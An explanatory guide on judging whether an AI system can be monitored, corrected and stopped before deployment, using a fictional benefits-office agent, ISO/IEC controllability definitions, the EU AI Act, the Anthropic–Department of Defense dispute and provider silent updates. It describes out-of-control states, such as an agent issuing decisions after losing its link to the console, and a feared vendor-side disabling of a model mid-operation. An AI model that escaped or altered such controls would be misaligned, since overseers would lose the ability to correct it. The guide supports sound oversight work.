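# Assessing whether an AI system can be controlled before deployment, and when to decline to deploy it

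## What it means to control an AI system, and who decides to deploy it

Controlling an AI system means being able to see what it is doing while it runs, correct it and stop it. Before an organisation starts using a system, it has to work out whether its staff could do all three. If they could not, the organisation can look for another system, narrow the task or decline to deploy. A decision not to deploy can be permanent, temporary or limited to one purpose.

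Many organisations use AI that they did not make. A bank or a local council, for example, may rent a model from an AI company and reach it over the internet. The AI company is the provider, the organisation that develops or supplies the model. The bank or council is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work and is responsible for the results. To the deployer, the model is an external model, because another organisation owns it, runs it and can change it. The deployer may therefore have only some of the controls, even though it is responsible for the results.

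### A fictional benefits office

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office decides each day whether to continue people's payments in 1,000 cases. Caseworkers now make these decisions and get 2% wrong, or 20 a day. The office wants to give the work to an AI agent built on a model hosted on a provider's computers. In trials the agent gets 4% of cases wrong, which would be 40 a day at the office's volume. An error may stop a payment to someone who is entitled to it or continue a payment to someone who is not.

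Unlike a chatbot, an agent takes actions as well as answering questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes agents that write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. The company adds that agents have more room to misread what a user wants because they act with less human oversight. In the benefits office, the agent would read the case file, apply the rules and issue the decision.

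The EU's AI Act already covers systems of this sort. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples for the Act, describes a system that works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though a person makes the final decision. It exempts a tool that only summarises medical reports, so long as the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. The Act regulates AI in benefit decisions because, according to its *Recital 58*, recipients typically depend on their benefits and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority that pays them. The high-risk rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS,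 of the amendment that postponed them.

### Who decides, and what counts as deployment

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. One organisation can be both. If the benefits office commissions the agent and puts it into service under its own name, it appears to meet the definition of the agent's provider, while the AI company remains the provider of the underlying model. The Act calls anyone who integrates a model into a system a "downstream provider", whether the model is their own or comes from another company under contract.

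At least two decisions therefore come before the agent's first case. The AI company decides to offer its model to customers, and the office decides to use it to judge whether people keep their payments. The company may not have had this use in mind when it released the model, so its decision cannot substitute for the office's own.

Deployment includes use by an organisation's own staff as well as public release. Charlotte Stix and colleagues reviewed existing law in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and found that several legal frameworks treat an organisation as a deployer when it uses a system internally. A benefits office whose caseworkers put questions to a chatbot has deployed the chatbot, even if no claimant sees it. The European Commission lists a nearly identical use as high-risk, in which a chatbot answers a case handler's legal questions about an individual's application for care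 benefits.

AI developers also use their own models before they sell them, or without ever selling them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the tool exists but is not yet doing work. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, according to Pistillo (2025) in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. He treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers such use. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use, which suggests that it does, but the Act also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. In internal deployment the provider and the deployer are the same company, and Kwon and Casper note that outsiders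 see none of the signals that follow a public launch, such as user reports and press coverage.

It is harder to say whether a pilot counts as deployment. Under Article 3, "testing in real-world conditions" does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if the test meets conditions set elsewhere in the Act. For decisions about control, though, the useful threshold is when the system's output begins to affect real people or real work. Nobody can lose a payment if the benefits office runs the agent on copies of old cases. But once the agent decides even a few live cases, the people in those cases need someone who can step in, just as they would after a full launch.

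### Controllability: the ISO/IEC definition

The fullest definition of what it takes to control an AI system is in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024), a joint technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The specification applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

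The ISO/IEC specification defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system works. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, which can be a separate piece of software. Because the controller must be external, an AI system does not control itself under this definition. A model that checks its own answers may make fewer mistakes, but the checking does not give anyone outside it a way to intervene. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible.

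A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- It can represent its states to a controller, well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and doing so changes its state.

A state is a stage of the system's operation, which a controller recognises from internal parameters or observable behaviour. ISO/IEC recommend that designers choose states that are meaningful in the organisation's work and last long enough to test. Qualified people should be able to observe each state, for instance through logs, and a defined set of operations should lead to it. For the benefits agent, these might be "waiting for documents", "decision drafted", "decision sent" and "paused".

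The ability to monitor an agent and the ability to stop it are each of limited use without the other. Suppose a screen in the office shows the agent stopping payments at three times the normal rate, but staff can't halt the agent. Now suppose the office has a stop switch that works perfectly, but staff wouldn't know when to use it because the agent keeps no record they can read.

The specification counts a state as safe only if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including uncertain ones. If the office cannot tell whether the agent is working properly, it should treat the agent as being in an unsafe state until it finds out.

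Controllers act through control points, the parts of a system's interface where they can intervene. A control point can be a physical switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The benefits office might have a pause button, an approval step before a letter goes out, and a setting that restricts the agent to certain kinds of case. According to ISO/IEC, using a control point takes time, energy and other resources, and can have side effects on the surroundings. If staff pause the agent at noon, the afternoon's cases wait unless the office has a fallback, a way of doing the work without the AI system that is kept ready for use.

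In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, sometimes with a confirmation. The transfer itself corrects nothing, so when a caseworker takes over a case from the software supervising the agent, the agent's last action stands until the caseworker changes it. ISO/IEC also warn that both sides may be uncertain during a handover. The caseworker may not know which checks the agent has finished, and the agent may keep working on a case that a person has already taken.

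The worst condition in the specification is the "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". ISO/IEC list mostly mundane causes, including a broken communication link, a defect, a shortage of resources and a security problem. The benefits agent would be out of control if it lost its connection to the office's console but kept issuing decisions, even if it wasn't resisting anyone.

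ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", so anyone planning a deployment has to establish it before relying on a supervisor. Appointing a supervisor with full authority over the agent does not give the system a working stop switch or a readable log. Those have to be in the system already, and the specification includes methods for testing that they are. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), still a draft in November 2025, builds on the specification and covers human control and monitoring.

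### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Control means measures, taken before or during operation, that prevent failures. Oversight means watching, reviewing and governing a system to detect, correct or discourage failures.

A car's fuel injection system is an example of control. It works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build its limits into the machinery in advance. A bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it. The fraud has already happened, but the bank can repair the damage because the money is still recoverable.

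Oversight can also prevent a failure, but only by triggering control. Suppose an alarm sounds when the benefits agent stops an unusual number of payments. The alarm protects claimants only if someone can halt the agent before the decisions take effect. Otherwise, the office just learns sooner what has gone wrong.

The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end. If the system is the line alone, the inspector oversees it from outside. If the system includes the inspector, the inspector is part of its control, because faulty goods never leave the building. Manheim and Homewood accept either description but want the organisation to state which it is using and how the arrangement is meant to prevent or repair a given failure.

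Regulators do not all divide the terms this way. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. This demanding definition includes the power to intervene, but when people use "oversight" loosely, an office can easily report that it has human oversight when all it has is someone reading logs. Under Manheim and Homewood's distinction, the office has to say whether that person can stop anything.

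### Forms of human involvement

A person can have a role in a system's operation at several points, and the usual arrangements differ mainly in when the person acts.

In the closest arrangement, which practitioners call "human in the loop", a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The benefits agent would draft 1,000 decisions a day, and a caseworker would accept or reject every one. The label covers very different jobs. Manheim and Homewood describe a range from making the substantive decision, with the AI as an aid, to ticking a box in an essentially automated process.

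With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Pilots work this way with automatic flight guidance, which they may use only within set limits of altitude, speed and weather. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the person needs to be able to override an output, disregard it or suspend the system. The checklist also calls for a formal "stop-the-line" authority, so that an operator who suspects a system-wide problem can halt the system without fear of reprisal. The benefits agent could help by passing difficult cases to a caseworker. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts a person when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. It cautions that systems do not do this by default and may carry on even when they detect high uncertainty,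 unless their designers have built in a way to hand the case over.

A "human after the loop" reviews decisions after they take effect. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. At the benefits office, that would be 100 decisions a day. Appeals are also a form of this review, because they prompt a person to look at a contested decision again. The value of such review depends on the time to harm, which is the time between a system's error and the damage it does. The office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but repayment may come too late if the claimant has already missed a rent payment.

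An organisation can combine these arrangements, for instance by approving every decision to stop a payment and sampling the decisions to continue one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that designers can deliberately set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still have to wait for approval. That choice may not last once people get used to the system. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent. Without any formal decision, experienced users moved from checking each action towards approving actions automatically and watching the agent, though they also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual.

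## Deciding first whether the purpose is acceptable

An organisation should decide whether a system's purpose is acceptable before it tests whether it can control the system. Control makes a system do what its operators want, so if they want something wrong, a system they can steer precisely and correct within seconds will do it more effectively than a faulty one. Suppose a government told the benefits office to stop payments to claimants who had criticised a minister. An agent with a readable log and reliable control points would carry out that order more dependably than one without them.

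Manheim and Homewood conclude that neither control nor oversight can settle whether an organisation should develop or deploy an application at all, and that this decision requires broader risk management and discussion across society.

Police facial recognition shows how easily people skip the question of whether a system's purpose is acceptable. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from Michigan, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to blurry footage of a theft. Police held him for 30 hours. A more accurate system might have spared him, but it would not answer the objection some people have that police facial recognition exposes poor people to more penalties than rich people. Greater accuracy may even increase that disparity.

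In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, the abstract for a conference session, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) observed that research on fairness in computing had mostly tried to improve models and systems, and that people trained in machine learning seldom discussed whether to build a system at all. They asked whether engineers should judge a task by intuition alone, and what engineers could use to defend a refusal to their superiors. It helps to say exactly what is wrong, because some objections rule a project out and others only call for a different design.

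### Four objections

Sometimes a project's aim is wrong. Since 2020, the American Institute of Architects has barred its members from designing execution chambers or cells for long-term solitary confinement. The architect Raphael Sperry had campaigned for this rule since 2003. According to Prospect, he and his colleagues argued that the quality of a prison's design matters less than whether the people inside should be there. A better building could not answer that objection. People disagree about which aims are wrong, including capital punishment, so an organisation that refuses a project on this ground has to argue for its view.

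In other cases the aim is lawful, even generous, but the way it is pursued wrongs people. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) examines a system in Los Angeles that matched homeless people with housing. The system encouraged applicants to document their dependency on illegal drugs, since this made them more eligible for subsidised shelter. The police could easily get the same information. The system also counted prison as "secure housing", so an applicant's arrest could be recorded as a success. A housing agency could address much of this problem by asking for less information or closing its files to the police.

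Redesign does not always help. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. Examples include tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or a student will drop out. Organisations usually defend these tools as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and her co-authors identify seven recurring flaws that undermine this defence, and argue that developers cannot easily fix them with technical changes.

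Several of the flaws remain even if the predictions are accurate:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court might know exactly which defendants will miss a hearing and still do better to send them a reminder than to jail them.
- The thing predicted may be a poor substitute for the thing that matters. One American health algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a correct forecast of costs underrated how ill the Black patients were.
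- People need a way to contest decisions about themselves, but a serious appeals process uses up much of the money and time that automation was meant to save.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the benefits agent, because the agent checks a claimant's present circumstances against eligibility rules. It would apply in full if the office added a score for how likely each claimant was to commit fraud next year.

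A third objection is that nobody can do the task. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained software on 1,856 photographs of Chinese men and reported that it could tell criminals from non-criminals with almost 90% accuracy. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed out that the non-criminals in the published examples wore white-collared shirts and seemed to be smiling slightly, so the software may have learned to recognise shirts and expressions. The deeper problem is that a criminal record depends on whom the police arrest and whom the courts convict, as well as on what people do, and more photographs would not solve it. An organisation could observe, correct and stop such a system and still be unable to identify criminals with it.

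Finally, building the system may itself do harm, even if nobody uses it. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, was on a team that hoped to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants before trial. Prospect reports that after talking to community organisers, she concluded that even modelling defendants' behaviour would make the team complicit in the way society characterises people in custody. The team modelled judges instead and built a tool that measured the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty. A less contested example is a company that builds a face database by copying millions of photographs without permission, which invades people's privacy before anyone searches the database. Anyone with such an objection has to raise it before development, because a review just before launch comes too late to prevent the harm.

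### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans

For some purposes the law has already decided. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It bans AI systems that:

- use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm;
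- exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect;
- score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or belongs to an unrelated context;
- predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, although police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime;
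- create or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV;
- infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- identify people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, except to find victims of certain crimes and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes.

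The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Each of the four objections has a counterpart in the list. Social scoring can pursue a lawful aim by means that treat people unjustly. According to the Act's recitals, emotion recognition may lack a sound scientific basis, so the task may not be possible. The ban on scraping images of faces applies to building a database, even before anyone uses it.

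The benefits agent appears to fall outside all these bans, but a small change could bring it inside one. If the agent treated a claimant worse because of unpaid library fines or quarrels with neighbours, the office could be engaged in social scoring. If the agent pressed claimants in debt to accept less than they were owed, it could be exploiting their economic situation.

A purpose can be unacceptable even if Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not prohibit it. The Act prohibits only the practices legislators could agree to ban, and it does not cover systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

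### What to do with a prohibited proposal

Organisations also need a procedure for proposals that fail. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, has written one for justice agencies as part of its framework for assessing AI. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix B* has four steps:

1. Do not buy or implement the system, and halt any procurement immediately.
2. Document the prohibition. The agency completes a classification memo that states which signs of a prohibited system applied and why it could not mitigate the violations.
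3. Explore alternatives. The agency returns to the problem that the system was meant to solve, considers other approaches, including ones without AI, and consults stakeholders.
4. Share the lessons inside the organisation, so that nobody proposes the same kind of system again, and tell peers in the sector about it.

Suppose a manager at the benefits office proposes to score claimants for fraud from their personality traits. The office halts the purchase, records that it found no lawful way to do this, and then asks why the manager wanted the score. If most overpayments happen because claimants report changes in income late, a monthly text message might recover more money than the score would have. The third step is easy to skip once a proposal has been rejected, but skipping it leaves the original problem unsolved, and someone will probably propose another score.

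The protocol assumes that an agency can recognise a prohibited system. Deciding whether a use is acceptable is much harder when the law permits it, the customer insists on it and the supplier believes it is wrong.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The dispute went to court in 2026, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out its history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

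American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always excluded the two disputed uses. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its models.

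In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons, for different reasons. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a job in which mistakes could be so grave. A better model could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but it would not fix the gaps in surveillance law and might make them more worrying.

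The department argued that Anthropic should not decide how the military could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. In a memo of 2 March, he argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

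On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he warned, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The two sides kept negotiating, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

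Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because two statutes were involved. In California, Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August, after seeing the government's full record. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into models already running on military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public criticism. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misapplied the procurement law. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), her order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

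The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the other statute and in April refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military procurement during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the designation.

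Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September. They found that the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly and honestly enforces limits on its product is not a supply chain risk under the statute.

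The two rulings coexist because they concern separate statutes. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the D.C. decision lets the department keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A bipartisan group of former officials filed a brief backing the request, in which they called the ruling a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.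 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted it would probably agree to rehear the case.

Without waiting for the courts, the department was preparing by September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### When a contribution becomes complicity

Anthropic was worried about helping others conduct the surveillance or fire the weapons. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin analyse this kind of responsibility in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In their account, a person who knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong is complicit, even without wanting the wrong to happen. Someone who plans and carries out the wrong jointly with others is more than an accomplice, because the wrong is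 partly their own.

Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the contributor is for their own act, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and whether they knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong;
- how much the contribution matters, including how essential it is and whether anyone can reverse it;
- how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

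Suppose a minister secretly orders the benefits office to cut off disabled claimants who are legally entitled to their payments. The AI company that supplies the model to thousands of customers knows nothing about it and bears little or no blame. That changes if a newspaper exposes the scheme and the company keeps serving the office. A contractor who adjusts the office's AI agent to find pretexts for refusing disabled people is far more to blame, because the scheme depends on that work and the contractor knows what it is for. A caseworker who approves the refusals under threat of dismissal also contributes, but less voluntarily. The manager who welcomes the savings shares the minister's purpose. If someone else would have done the contractor's job, the contractor's work was less essential, but the contractor still contributed.

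Complicity is always a reason against acting, but Lepora and Goodin think other reasons can outweigh it. They discuss the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where some of the killers controlled the distribution of aid. Agencies that stayed strengthened the killers but also kept refugees alive. An agency could admit its complicity and still believe it was right to stay. An engineer might similarly justify improving a pre-trial algorithm on the ground that fewer defendants would wait in jail. Barabas decided against it, but their theory does not imply that everyone in her position should do the same.

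The knowledge requirement is hard to apply to companies that sell general-purpose models, because they rarely know what each customer is doing. Anthropic could not observe how the department used Claude, so accepting "all lawful uses" would have removed its only limit on that use. Anthropic also could not have claimed ignorance afterwards, because a company is responsible for what it should have foreseen, and its chief executive had already warned in writing that the two uses were dangerous.

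### Should companies leave purposes to elected governments?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious objection to any supplier that sets limits on a democratic government. Voters can remove a government and courts can review what it does, whereas a company's leaders answer mainly to its owners. If only a handful of companies make the most capable models, their terms could work like laws that no legislature passed. The armed forces also need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation.

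But a company that refuses to help the government do something does not stop the government from doing it. Amodei acknowledged that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin likewise treated the department's freedom to choose its vendor as undisputed. This reply is weaker when a supplier is hard to replace. The government gave itself six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that it could not switch immediately. A supplier whose product is already part of military operations has more power over its customer than one that declines at the start.

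The law may also barely cover a new use. Anthropic argued this about surveillance, and the EU AI Act has a similar gap because it exempts military systems. A promise to allow every lawful use also covers whatever later governments make lawful.

Suppliers may know things about their products that governments do not. Amodei presented his proposals as based on how these particular models behave and fail, not on greater knowledge of military operations. That reasoning supports a limit on autonomous weapons while the models are unreliable. It gives less support to a limit on surveillance, because that limit depends more on a judgement about rights, in which a company has no special expertise.

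The objection is most convincing against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations. If Anthropic expected a phone call before each exception, as Michael testified, the department had good reason to worry. The records of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contain no evidence that the company sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy. The objection is much weaker against a limit that the customer can read before signing. Henderson's dissent relies on a similar distinction. Anyone who thinks that architects may refuse to design execution chambers already accepts that people may openly refuse lawful work.

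Inside companies, the people who build a system often have the least say over its purpose. Barocas and colleagues note that an engineer may flag a project as unacceptable, but someone more senior usually decides whether it goes ahead. Google employees faced this in 2018, when they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

A public body has less freedom than a company to reject a purpose. The benefits office is legally required to decide claims, so it cannot refuse because its managers dislike the eligibility rules. It can refuse an unlawful order and tell ministers that a rule is doing harm. Unless the law requires it to use AI, it can also decide claims without the agent.

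## Finding out what you control when someone else owns the model or the infrastructure

The US defence department feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Every organisation that uses an external model runs a similar risk, usually with much less bargaining power. Once an organisation has accepted a purpose for the system, it should work out which controls its own staff hold and which belong to the provider, a cloud company or a government.

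### Mapping control over four layers

An AI service has four layers, and a different organisation may own each one:

- the data, meaning the records the system reads and any copies it leaves behind;
- the model, which consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training;
- the computers that run the model;
- the prompts, outputs and tools around the model, including hidden instructions, safety filters and the software that lets an agent act.

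For each layer, the organisation asks who can see it, change it, stop it and restore it. Restoring means bringing back the service, or an earlier version of it, after something goes wrong. The organisation asks about this separately because a deployer can always stop using a hosted model but may be unable to restore it.

The organisation can fill in the map as follows:

1. Follow one case through the system from start to finish, and list every company whose software or machines handle it.
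2. Answer the four questions for each layer with the name of a company or a job title. "The vendor" is too vague if three vendors are involved.
3. Record the evidence for each answer, such as a contract clause, the provider's documentation or a demonstration.
4. Note how long each action takes and whose help it needs. A provider that restores service within two working days is little use to an office that must pay people tomorrow.
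5. Treat every blank as a control the organisation does not have, just as ISO/IEC treat an uncertain state as unsafe.
6. Repeat the exercise when a supplier, contract or model version changes.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give a more detailed map in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, with eight layers, one of which is the system's memory. Four layers are enough for a first assessment, but if an agent remembers earlier cases, the organisation should also ask who can delete those memories.

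Control can differ even within one layer, since a deployer may own its records but have no control over the copies it sends to a provider. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* notes that Microsoft restricted access to the model because of this policy. A customer who objected could stop sending data but could not delete what Anthropic already held.

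### Hosted models, rented clouds and downloaded weights

Most deployers use a model on its provider's computers, through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, or on their own machines. The last option requires downloading the model's weights, so it exists only for models whose developers publish them.

| | Provider's hosted model | Model in a rented cloud | Downloaded weights on own machines |
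|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | The deployer and the provider | The deployer and the cloud company, and sometimes the provider | The deployer |
| Who can change the model | The provider | The provider and the cloud company | The deployer |
| Who can stop the service | The deployer, the provider or a government | The same three, and the cloud company | The deployer, or a government that bans its use |
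| Who can restore it | The provider | The provider and the cloud company | The deployer, if it has backups and spare machines |
| Main gains | The strongest models and little technical work | Strong models next to the deployer's other systems | A fixed version, private data and no provider who can withdraw it |
| Main costs | Dependence on one company | Dependence on two companies | Hardware, specialist staff and usually a weaker model |

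A rented cloud gives less independence than it may seem to. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. A cloud company can also change how a model behaves. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same OpenAI model can give different answers on the two services. A deployer should therefore test the model through the service it will use.

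Cloud customers can sometimes keep using a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but AWS listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An organisation can also rent machines from a cloud company and run a model with published weights on them. It then controls the model, although the cloud company can still close the account or suffer an outage.

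A deployer that runs downloaded weights on its own machines has a copy that no provider can alter or switch off. Besides buying the hardware, it has to pay people to install the model, keep the machines secure, watch for faults, test each new version and respond when the system fails at night. It also needs people who can build safeguards. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that many of the protections in a company's own chatbot may be missing when other developers connect to the underlying model directly. Downloaded weights leave the deployer with even more safeguards to build. If only one engineer knows how to restart the system, the organisation now depends on that engineer instead of a provider.

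The strongest models are rarely available this way. The law firm Bristows writes in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) that frontier models usually need hardware on the scale of a data centre. Open models often need much less hardware, but usually reach the same performance several months later. For a narrow task such as checking documents against fixed rules, a slightly older model may be good enough.

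Many organisations accept the dependence. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of UK organisations said cost and performance outweighed their concerns about relying on foreign technology. Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, told Birchall that independence is a matter of degree and that companies should secure control over the parts that matter most. The map can help an organisation find those parts.

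### Silent updates

A provider can change a service without changing its name. It might retrain the model, compress it to run more cheaply, rewrite its hidden instructions, adjust a safety filter or send some requests to a different model. An undisclosed change that alters the service's behaviour is a silent update. If a silent update doubled the benefits agent's error rate, the agent would make 80 errors a day while the office still planned for 40.

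Abraham and Bucknall studied what nine providers and seven hosts disclose about such changes. Hosts are companies that run other firms' models for customers. The providers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater scored them on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety tests, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary customer access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently.

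The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. On the questions that matter most to a deployer, Abraham and Bucknall found that:

- all nine providers expose versioned identifiers, which are model names that include a version or date;
- five document an identifier that customers can pin, so that their software keeps asking for the same version;
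- two publish a list showing which exact version each general name currently refers to;
- none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one the provider evaluated for safety.

General model names are risky because providers redirect them to different models. "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek published notes on these releases, but a customer who never read them could have missed every release.

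Pinning a version helps, but the provider supplies the version name, and the customer cannot check that the weights, hidden instructions and filters behind it are the ones the provider tested. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem because it named the exact version it evaluated, although some of its published figures came from other internal versions.

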